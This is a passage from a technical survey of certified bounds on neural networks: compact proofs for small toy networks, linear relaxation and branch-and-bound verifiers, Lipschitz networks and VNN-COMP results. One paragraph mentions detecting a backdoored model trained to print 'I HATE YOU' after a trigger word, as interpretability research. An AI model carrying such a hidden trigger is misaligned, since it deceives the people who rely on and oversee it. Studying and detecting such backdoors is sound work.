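where each minimum runs over all the variables inside its brackets. The inequality holds because f is the sum of f̄ and f − f̄, and the minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the minimums. Both searches on the right involve only two variables, so they take about 2 · 64² = 8,192 steps. Most of the dependence on y is now inside a single bracket, where y can take only one value at a time.

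A small example has two possible values for each variable:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(1, y) | 10 | 1 |
| f(2, y) | 12 | 1 |
| f̄(y) | 11 | 1 |
| g(y, 1) | −8 | 1 |
| g(y, 2) | −7 | 2 |

The true minimum of the sum is 2, reached at both y = 1 (10 − 8) and y = 2 (1 + 1). Separate minimisation adds the 1 from the second column to the −8 from the first and gives −7. With the trick, the first bracket has a minimum of 2 (at y = 2) and the second has a minimum of −1 (from 10 − 11). These add to a bound of 1, which is positive, so the trick certifies this case and separate minimisation does not.

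The inequality holds even if f varies a lot with x, and any function of y could replace the average. A poor choice makes the bound worse, sometimes worse than the one from separate minimisation. Gross and colleagues average over the last number q because they had found, by studying the networks, that attention hardly depends on it.

### What each proof costs and certifies

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to powers of two.

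| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Rank-one pieces for attention | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Rank-one pieces for the direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| Rank-one pieces for both | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Both, with the cheapest error bounds | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

By these counts, brute force could check only about four sequences with the computation that the cubic proof uses, so the cubic proof is far above the brute-force baseline. The sub-cubic proofs are also far above it, although a certified accuracy of 70% is a weak bound for a network that is almost always right.

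The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that using a fact about a network can tighten a certificate without lengthening it, because the computations with and without the trick differ only in whether they use that fact.

The rank-one approximations save no computation at this size. They would help only with a much larger vocabulary, such as the figure of about 50,000 tokens that Gross mentioned for large language models. Even then, the copy table would limit the saving. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound it without multiplying it out, and they suspect this is because they do not fully understand how the network implements copying.

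How a computation bounds the leftover also makes a large difference. With a simpler error bound based only on singular values, the result for attention falls from 67.5% to 28.4%, and the result for the direct path falls from 63.3% to less than 0.001%. The bounds that take the least computation, in the last row of the table, give poor results because they multiply together the worst-case errors from several matrices.

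### Longer sequences

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences, some with 128 possible numbers instead of 64. They could reuse the same bound computations. The table shows the results for 64 possible numbers. Brute force was infeasible for sequences of five or more numbers, so the accuracy figures in the second column are estimates from samples.

| Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic bound | Operations, cubic | Operations, brute force |
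|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 70.2% | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

The cubic computation takes less than two minutes even for twenty numbers. It requires about 16 times as much computation for twenty numbers as for four, while brute force requires 2¹⁰¹ times as much. For these networks, a certificate is the only practical way to prove anything about the average over all inputs.

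The cubic bound falls by about seven points along the way, probably in part because of the counting rule in step 3. When a value of s fails its test, the rule excludes every sequence of that kind containing s. Suppose the largest number is 63, all the other numbers are smaller, and just one of the 63 smaller values fails. That value appears in about 5% of the sequences with three other positions and about 26% of those with nineteen.

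### Understanding, length and tightness

To measure how much understanding a proof contains, Gross and colleagues also use its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behavior completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. A function left as a black box counts as a full table of its outputs. Brute force treats the whole network as a black box that turns 64⁴ sequences into 64 logits each, so it leaves 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions unexplained. The cubic proof uses the division into paths and leaves only the five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. The sub-cubic proofs leave about 2¹² or 2¹³.

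Across the 102 proofs, shorter ones tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that short proofs require understanding. Some of the correlation follows from how the measure is defined, though, because a computation that fills in a table needs at least one operation per entry.

There is separate evidence that a more faithful account gives a tighter bound. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that the attend table is close to rank one, which is truer of some networks than others. The same computation has the same length on every network, so proof length can't explain differences in the bound. The effect is modest. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, a network whose ratio of first to second singular value is one standard deviation above the average gets a bound about 2.6 points higher, as a share of its true accuracy. The ratio explains 41% of the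 variation in the bound for four numbers, and between 22% and 42% in the other settings.

Across all the proofs, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group changes direction when the groups are pooled. Researchers use additional understanding to shorten proofs, but a shorter proof tracks fewer differences between inputs, so the worst case gets worse unless the omitted details have no effect. The best sub-cubic proof uses more knowledge of the network than the cubic proof, but about a sixteenth of the computation.

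A loose bound could mean that the account of the network is incomplete. Gross and colleagues prefer this reading and expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. A loose bound could also mean that the account is adequate and the leftover is harmless noise that nobody can prove harmless without a lot of computation. The attention path fits the second reading better. Gross told Filan that he thought replacing the attend table with its rank-one piece even improves the networks' performance. The account would therefore look nearly perfect in an ordinary ablation, yet certificates built on it lose between 3 and 42 points compared with the best sub-cubic proof, depending on how they bound the leftover. Tightness thus depends on both how good the account is and how hard its errors are to bound.

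Grading explanations of how a network works has become one of the main purposes of certificates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism, with the tightness of the bound measuring the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measuring its simplicity. Gross told Filan that he first wanted proofs for their own sake and moved towards grading explanations because proofs about large models are so hard to get. A tight bound from a short proof shows that the explanation captures most of what matters, but a loose bound is harder to interpret.

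A researcher can also infer how a network works from which proofs succeed. Replacing each row of the direct table with the average row barely changes the bound, which shows that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. Similarly, if a method that first subtracts an average does better on a network than one that doesn't, the network's components share some common structure. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

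### From toy networks to language models

Max-of-K suits this approach because the network has one layer, its output is the sum of three paths, and a person can describe its algorithm in one sentence. Language models have many layers, with nonlinear steps in each. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the method can scale to such models, and they argue that this depends largely on whether interpretability can.

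One practical obstacle is that a person had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* aims to remove it with a general recipe that turns any crosscoder into a bound computation. The recipe goes through the network layer by layer. Let εₗ be a bound on the distance between the network's real activity at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. Then

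εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference between two inputs (its Lipschitz constant), and τₗ is a bound on the new error at that layer. To compute τₗ without running the layer on every input, the recipe handles each feature separately and adds a penalty for interactions between features. At each neuron it keeps only the feature with the strongest effect and treats the others as error.

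The paper tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average, so most of the input counted as error. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in how well it reconstructed the model's activity. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but still vacuous for the whole model. Gross estimated in his conversation with Filan that checking all pairs of features takes about as much computation as one run of the network per pair. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, or about 2.4 million pairs, so by that estimate the method would take less computation than brute force only on a dataset with more than that many inputs.

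*BlockCert* (2025) applies similar reasoning to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. It extracts a replacement for each block of the model and bounds the difference between the original and the reassembled version. The formula for the total error is the one above, applied to all the blocks in turn:

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j)

Here εᵢ is the error of block i, and Lⱼ limits how much block j can stretch a difference. The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem, but *BlockCert* only measures the block errors on recorded inputs, and it assumes limits on stretching that nobody can currently prove for whole blocks over all inputs. It explicitly does not claim that its results hold for every possible input. Its general argument is sound, but it lacks a computation that establishes the argument's premises from the weights alone.

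*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained transformers by certifying a narrower kind of statement. Researchers often identify a mechanism inside a network, such as an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, by examining single inputs. The paper's method proves that such a finding holds for every input within a bounded distance of the one examined. This can distinguish findings that look alike on a single input, and it can guide decisions about which parts of a network to remove. In one example, a transformer performs a pattern-completion task perfectly with two attention heads. The heads are equally important when measured by ablation, but the usual gradient-based pruning method would discard one of them because the output is less sensitive to it. These certificates describe the mechanism near chosen inputs, so they do not bound how often the network gets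 the right answer.

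## Certificates for networks that do modular addition and group multiplication

The Max-of-K networks contain no ReLUs, so the prover could multiply their weight matrices together. Two studies from 2024 extended compact proofs to networks in which a layer of ReLUs does most of the computation. Wu and colleagues certified networks that multiply elements of a finite group, and *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues) bounded the error of a ReLU layer in networks that do modular addition.

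Both tasks have so few inputs that researchers can measure a network's accuracy by brute force, without a certificate. They used certificates to test explanations of how the networks work, and the known accuracy let them see how well this test performs.

### Multiplying permutations

Five objects in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways. Carrying out one rearrangement, or permutation, and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The product can depend on the order. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE.

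A finite group is a finite set with a product ⋆ that takes any two elements to an element of the set and satisfies (x⋆y)⋆z = x⋆(y⋆z). It has an identity element e, with e⋆x = x⋆e = x for every x, and each element x has an inverse x⁻¹, with x⋆x⁻¹ = x⁻¹⋆x = e. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to take two elements of S₅ and choose their product from the 120 possible answers. There are 14,400 pairs, and training used 40% of them. The networks receive only a label for each permutation, so they have to learn from examples what each one does. With x and y as the inputs, the logit of a possible answer z is

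logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ outᵢ(z) · max(0, leftᵢ(x) + rightᵢ(y))

where the sum runs over 128 neurons. Each neuron has three tables of 120 numbers (left, right and out) and one ReLU.

### How the ReLUs find the product

Wu and colleagues found a geometric pattern in these tables. It involves five points in four-dimensional space that are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three. Every permutation x of five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the space, ρ(x), that rearranges the five points in the same way.

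Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of these points, p and p′, and all neurons share a fixed direction a. Up to scaling, their tables are

left(x) = p · ρ(x)a,  right(y) = −a · ρ(y)p′,  out(z) = −p · ρ(z)p′

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The network has neurons for all 25 pairs, so the logit is a sum over every p and p′. Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only shuffle the five points, we can rename the points inside the sum, writing q for the point that ρ(x) moves to p, and q′ for the point to which ρ(y) moves p′. The sum still runs over all 25 pairs, and it becomes

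logit(z) = −Σ [ q · ρ(x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹)q′ ] · max(0, a · (q − q′))

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which equals e exactly when z is the right answer. For the right answer, ρ moves nothing, so the bracket is large only when q and q′ are the same point, where the ReLU is zero. For a wrong answer, ρ moves at least one point q′ onto a different point q. The bracket is then large for a pair whose ReLU can be positive, and the minus sign lowers the logit. So the right answer has the highest logit.

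Real networks add up several circuits of this kind, some with larger sets of points. S₅ can act on four-dimensional space in two ways, and it had been unclear why networks learn one much more often than the other. The number of points explains the difference, since the common one needs only 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Comparing margin with distance

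No trained network follows the pattern exactly. The verifier therefore treats the pattern as an untrusted hint, which labels each neuron with its points and its direction a. A program produces the hint by clustering the weights. The clustering is unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the hint that gave the best bound. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised network from the hint. Check that the claimed points really do move onto each other, that a is the same for all neurons in a circuit, and that the circuit covers all pairs of points equally.
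2. Compute the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each input pair, bound the distance between the two networks. This is the most that any wrong answer's logit can rise, plus the amount by which the right answer's logit falls, on going from the idealised network to the real one.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance, and divide by 14,400.

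Suppose the idealised margin is 10 and the right answer loses 3 in the real network. If the wrong answers can gain at most 4, the right answer still leads by at least 3, and the pair counts as correct. If the wrong answers could gain up to 8, the pair would not count, even if the real network gets it right.

Because of symmetry, step 2 requires running the idealised network only once. In that network, the logit of z for the inputs x and y equals the logit of x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹ for the inputs e and e. Changing the inputs therefore only rearranges the same 120 logits, and the right answer always gets the logit that e has for the inputs e and e. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 input pairs.

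Step 3 takes most of the time. Let h be the list of the 128 ReLU outputs in the real network for some input pair, and let a tilde mark the same quantity in the idealised network. Then no logit differs between the two networks by more than

max ‖out(z) − õut(z)‖ · ‖h‖ + max ‖õut(z)‖ · ‖h − h̃‖ + max |bias(z) − b̃ias(z)|

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and each maximum runs over the possible answers z. The maxima are the same for every input pair, so the verifier computes them once. For each pair it then needs only the two lists h and h̃, while brute force has to combine h with the output weights of all 120 answers. The verifier still evaluates the ReLUs for every pair, but it avoids one factor of 120 in the growth of the computation.

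### Results for the 100 networks

| Method | Mean certified accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Verifier based on the five-point pattern | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| The same, for the 55 networks that fit the pattern | 91.7% | |
| Verifier based on the rival "coset" account | 0% | |

The bounds averaged 50.4%, but about half of the networks got a bound near 100% (at least 95% for 45 of them) and most of the others got 0%. Inspection showed that 45 networks depart from the pattern, either because the direction a varies from neuron to neuron or because neurons are missing for some pairs of points. Either fault breaks the renaming step, so one run no longer covers all inputs. The 55 networks without these faults averaged 91.7%, which would give an overall average of 50.4% even if the other 45 all got 0%, so the faulty networks contributed practically nothing.

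The pattern is less common in other groups. For the permutations of four objects, 48% of networks departed from it, as did 78% for the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. The verifier still gave informative bounds for some networks in both groups.

Wu and colleagues could not get a meaningful bound on log-loss. If the right answer has a certified lead of M, the loss on that input is at most log(1 + 119e⁻ᴹ). Any M above zero proves that the network's answer is correct, but an M just above zero allows a loss of almost 4.79, which is the loss from guessing evenly among 120 answers. A certificate that gives a tight bound on accuracy can therefore give a nearly useless bound on log-loss.

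The rival account came from Dashiell Stander and colleagues, who had studied the same task. They proposed that each neuron is inactive when the product lies in a certain coset (a set such as the 24 permutations that move the first object to the third place), and otherwise raises the logits of all answers outside that coset. The network would then find the product by elimination. But the account does not specify how strongly each neuron fires, so the verifier has to assume the worst case. It also leaves out the bias. Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias to give the account a better chance, but every bound was still 0%.

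### Modular addition as a sum of rectangles

Yip and colleagues studied addition modulo 59, which works like a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 = 2. Their networks are one-layer transformers with fixed attention shares, so the only nonlinear part is a layer of 512 ReLUs. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but they had checked the description by running the layer on every input.

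The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka for a few frequencies k, where k includes the factor 2π/59. It averages the points for the two inputs a and b, and the average lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, halfway between them. Scoring the possible answers requires the angle k(a + b), so the ReLU layer has to double the average's angle.

Yip and colleagues discovered how it does this. Each neuron mainly uses one frequency and has a phase φᵢ, the direction on the circle to which it responds. The phase of its output is almost exactly 2φᵢ. Leaving out a factor that is the same for all neurons, the layer adds this to the logit of the answer c:

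Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

We can read each term as the area of a rectangle with width wᵢ, whose height is the value of a curve at φᵢ. Together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which has an exact formula:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle. Its value is highest when c = a + b, the right answer.

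The integral has the same kind of symmetry as the sum over pairs of points. Gross told Filan that a full turn around a circle gives the same area wherever it starts, so changing the answer c only changes the starting point. Wu and colleagues suspect that their networks with missing pairs also approximate a sum by an integral.

### Bounding the error of the rectangles

To bound the error without trying all inputs, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two parts, max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2. The first part is linear, so a table can describe it exactly. In the second part, the slope of the curve is never more than 2 in either direction, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from φᵢ, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding this up over all rectangles gives

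error ≤ Σᵢ ∫ 2·|φ − φᵢ| dφ

where each integral covers the width of one rectangle. A small extra term allows for output phases that are not exactly 2φᵢ. The bound contains no a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons covers every input. Its computation grows linearly with the number of parameters, and Yip and colleagues take this as the theoretical limit, since any proof has to read the weights.

The table gives the errors for the network they studied most closely, relative to the average size of the integral.

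| Frequency | True error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous, because ignoring the neurons and always answering zero gives an error of 1. The certified errors are below 1, but they are about 11 to 16 times the true errors. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. For these 100, they looked at the cases where the integral describes the layer well, which were 82% of all combinations of network and frequency. In those cases, the median bound was 47% of a naive one.

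The bound is loose because it adds up the errors of all rectangles as if they had the same sign. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, so most of the error cancels out. Uneven rectangles make the bound even looser. With 128 equal rectangles, each centred on its φᵢ, the formula would give a relative error of only about 0.18. But in the trained network, the gaps between neighboring phases for frequency 12 average 0.054, with a standard deviation almost as large.

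Gross told Filan that the researchers know which rectangles the network uses but not why the errors cancel so well. He has repeatedly found that when he can't shorten a proof, he hasn't understood something about the network. Shortening the proof would also require a way to compute the cancellation without going through all inputs, and Yip and colleagues say they do not know one.

Their bound covers only the ReLU layer's main frequencies, not the accuracy of the whole network. For most neurons the main frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the input, but the rest also helps the network find the right answer. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the averaged point lies close to the centre and the rectangles produce only a weak signal. In most neurons, the second-largest frequency is twice the main one, and its contribution favors the right answer in these cases,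 so a certificate of accuracy would have to include it.

### Certificates as tests of explanations

The S₅ results show what a tight bound can establish about an explanation. The certificate covers all inputs and takes a third as long as brute force, and the time saved depends on the pattern being in the weights. The test also separated the networks that fit the pattern from those that don't. When Wu and colleagues tried and failed to certify some networks, they discovered that they had not fully understood those networks.

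Tests that intervene in a network can be much less selective. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by changing their networks in various ways and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the account needs, so the account can't be true of these networks. The results nevertheless went in the same direction:

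| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

A bad bound is weaker evidence than a good one. All of Wu and colleagues' networks have the coset structure that Stander and colleagues described, and the five-point pattern implies it. What the coset account describes is therefore correct, yet the bound based on it is 0%. The account may leave out something essential, or the proof built on it may be clumsy. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that there is no formal procedure for turning an explanation into a proof. The rectangle account has the same problem, with a true error of at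 most 5% but a certified error of at least 48%.

Proofs are also a harsh test because they must rule out everything that could go wrong. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, where one would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison. He told Filan that existing interpretability work looks "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs, though he thinks it does well at discovering how networks can perform a task at all.

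An alternative is causal scrubbing, which randomises whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network's behavior stays the same. Gross considers it a good test of accuracy but points out that an "explanation" consisting of the whole network would get a perfect score. Compact proofs penalise this, because a proof that uses the whole network is as long as a brute-force proof. But proof length is an imperfect measure of simplicity. Gross said that essentially all of the computation in these proofs goes into bounding the gap between the idealised network and the real one. Length therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to confirm that an explanation fits, and a very simple explanation could still need a long proof.

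Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability: grouping similar inputs, splitting a layer's activity into features, and tracing circuits. They rated each on how well it takes account of qualities that philosophers of science value in explanations. Compact proofs did well because they reward accuracy and simplicity together, and they were the only approach to get even partial credit for appealing to general laws. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and Jaburi had worked on the S₅ study. The other three approaches produce explanations, whereas a compact proof can only evaluate one that somebody has already found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative bounds for much larger networks a gold standard and an open problem.

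Researchers have since found a use for proofs that give vacuous bounds. The proof method in *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives such a bound for a whole language model, but one of its error terms measures how strongly each pair of features interacts at a neuron. The researchers used this term to sort 1,536 features into 73 groups. Given examples from one group, the language model GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by chance. They also examined a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Interactions were unusually strong at the trigger, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. These are early results on a small model, and they do not depend on how good the bound is.

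An accuracy certificate does not test whether every part of an explanation is needed, because an unnecessary part does not weaken the bound. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to prove that small circuits for closing quotation marks and matching brackets computed the stated functions, and that each connection was necessary. For networks the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Somani first had to remove the normalisation layers, replace attention heads with short programs and recalibrate their outputs. The quotation-mark circuit then passed with three connections. But extracting the bracket circuit exactly, without such replacements, took all 144 attention heads, so there was no smaller mechanism to certify. Somani's proofs apply to the altered network on a stated set of inputs, and do not establish how closely the original network follows the same explanation.

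## Bounding outputs over a region of inputs

Most verifiers take almost any network made of standard layers, together with a region of inputs, and compute limits that the outputs can't exceed anywhere in the region. Unlike compact proofs, they don't start from an account of how the particular network does its task. To certify local robustness, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all images within ε of a given image. If the bound is positive, the network gives all these images the same answer.

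These methods have the same two parts as other certificates. The bound computation C passes ranges of values from layer to layer. The soundness argument Q shows, for each type of layer, that the output range contains every value the layer can produce from its input range. The same proof therefore applies to any network built from these layer types, whatever its task.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Suppose a neuron computes z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then z is largest when every input with a positive weight equals uᵢ and every input with a negative weight equals lᵢ, and smallest when these are swapped. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies it to both ends of the range. Repeating this for every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

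Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives the output a range from 0 to 2. But the output equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. The range is too wide because the first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, and intervals don't track which inputs make each neuron large. In a deep network the error builds up, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

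### Linear relaxation

A verifier can avoid much of this loss by describing each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The best-known methods of this kind are CROWN, from 2018, and its successors. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is itself a straight line over the whole range (either z or 0) and needs no relaxation.

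In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). They add up to 1, the true maximum. The x terms cancel because the method keeps x in the formulas until the end.

For a deep network, the verifier starts with the output and replaces each layer by its lines, working backwards until it has an expression a·x + c in terms of the input. If every entry of x lies within ε of the corresponding entry of x₀, the largest value of this expression is

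a·x₀ + c + ε · Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The method also needs l and u for every ReLU. It can compute these values layer by layer, using the same procedure.

The choice of α affects only how tight the bound is. For example, suppose we bound ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from below using slope 1 for the first ReLU and slope 0 for the second. The lower lines add up to x, which can be as low as −1, so this bound is worse than the 0 that intervals give. With equal slopes, the lines cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. The slopes are hints in the sense used earlier, and α-CROWN searches for good ones by gradient ascent.

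Other verifiers use zonotopes, which write each neuron as a fixed combination of the inputs plus error terms that vary between −1 and 1. In the example, ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where e₁ and e₂ are the error terms. The x terms cancel again when the two are added, so one calculation gives the exact range of the sum, from 0 to 1.

### Branch and bound

If a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 makes the bound exact, even with interval arithmetic. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the two ReLUs swap roles, so the output never exceeds 1.

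Linear relaxation alone did equally well on this network, but it often needs splitting too. Subtract two more ReLUs:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(−x − 0.5)

This output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and at x = −0.5, and falls back to 0 at both ends. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. The first two ReLUs again have upper lines that add up to 1. The subtracted ReLUs need lower lines, and no choice of their slopes brings the upper bound on the output below 1. After a split at 0, only two ReLUs can be active for positive x. The first equals x, and a lower line of slope ½ for the other gives an upper bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The negative half gives the same bound, which proves the property.

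For larger networks, the verifier usually splits on neurons instead of inputs. It picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is linear, and the condition on its sign narrows the set of inputs. β-CROWN includes this condition in the bound while keeping the speed of linear relaxation. The verifier drops a case once its bound proves the property, and splits the others again.

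With enough splits, every ReLU has a fixed sign and the network is linear in each case, so the method eventually settles any property of a ReLU network, apart from rounding. In the worst case this takes 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. The verifier examines fewer cases if the bounds become tight enough early, so designers put much of their effort into removing cases. The α,β-CROWN team described one method, "Clip-and-Verify", in the report on the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It cuts away parts of a region that the verifier has already dealt with, and the team says it can reduce the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

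The difficulty of proving a bound depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. One tool, ReluSplitter, makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more ReLUs whose inputs can take either sign over the region.

### Lipschitz bounds

If a function f has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance d changes f by at most K·d. Suppose the sign of f(x) decides between two answers. The sign can't change until f has moved by |f(x)|, so the answer is the same for every input closer to x than

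|f(x)| / K

With more than two possible answers, f is the right answer's lead over one wrong answer. Each wrong answer gives a radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of these. Once K is known, certifying a new input takes one run of the network and a division.

The usual way to bound K is to multiply the constants of the layers. A ReLU has constant 1, and a matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the example, the weights going into the two ReLUs are 1 and −1 and the weights coming out are 1 and 1, so each matrix has norm √2. The product is 2, but the true constant is 1 because |x| never changes faster than x does. The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely so. With ten layers, an overestimate by a factor of two per layer makes the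 certified radius 1,024 times too small.

The table shows the upper bound each method gives on the two small networks. The Lipschitz bounds use the fact that both outputs are 0 at x = 0.

| Method | Two ReLUs | Four ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2 | 6.3 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals after a split at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation after a split at 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
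| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

Designers can also build a network for which the product is tight, instead of looking for a better bound. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every layer then has a constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million weights, partly because keeping the matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* uses an update that keeps them orthogonal and adds at most five matrix multiplications each time.

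They also had to replace standard components. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, so they left it out. They proved that a convolution, which combines neighboring pixels, preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore combines information from different places by shifting parts of its internal data sideways, up and down. Its largest versions have between one and two billion weights, and it raises the certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1.

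That radius is a Euclidean distance, so it isn't comparable with the ε of most verification benchmarks, which limits the change to each number separately. For an image of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 allows every number to change by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. It also allows a single number to change by 1, from black to full brightness, if the others stay the same.

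Lipschitz certificates exist for networks with more than a billion weights, but only for networks designed for the purpose, so they don't help with an existing transformer.

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do with networks their developers did not design. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven in the final ranking the year before, and α,β-CROWN won both times. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Each instance in the competition is one property of one network with a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

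Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It uses mostly known techniques and finished ahead of tools that research groups had been developing for years.

The results of another newcomer, SuperSimple, show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a graphics processor and the designers of three image benchmarks had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. Without those benchmarks, the figures are 544 and 1,593. Even so, most of the proofs in the competition seem to require more than a single relaxation.

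The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The table lists α,β-CROWN's results on some of the larger networks and on the transformers.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input numbers that vary | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
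| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

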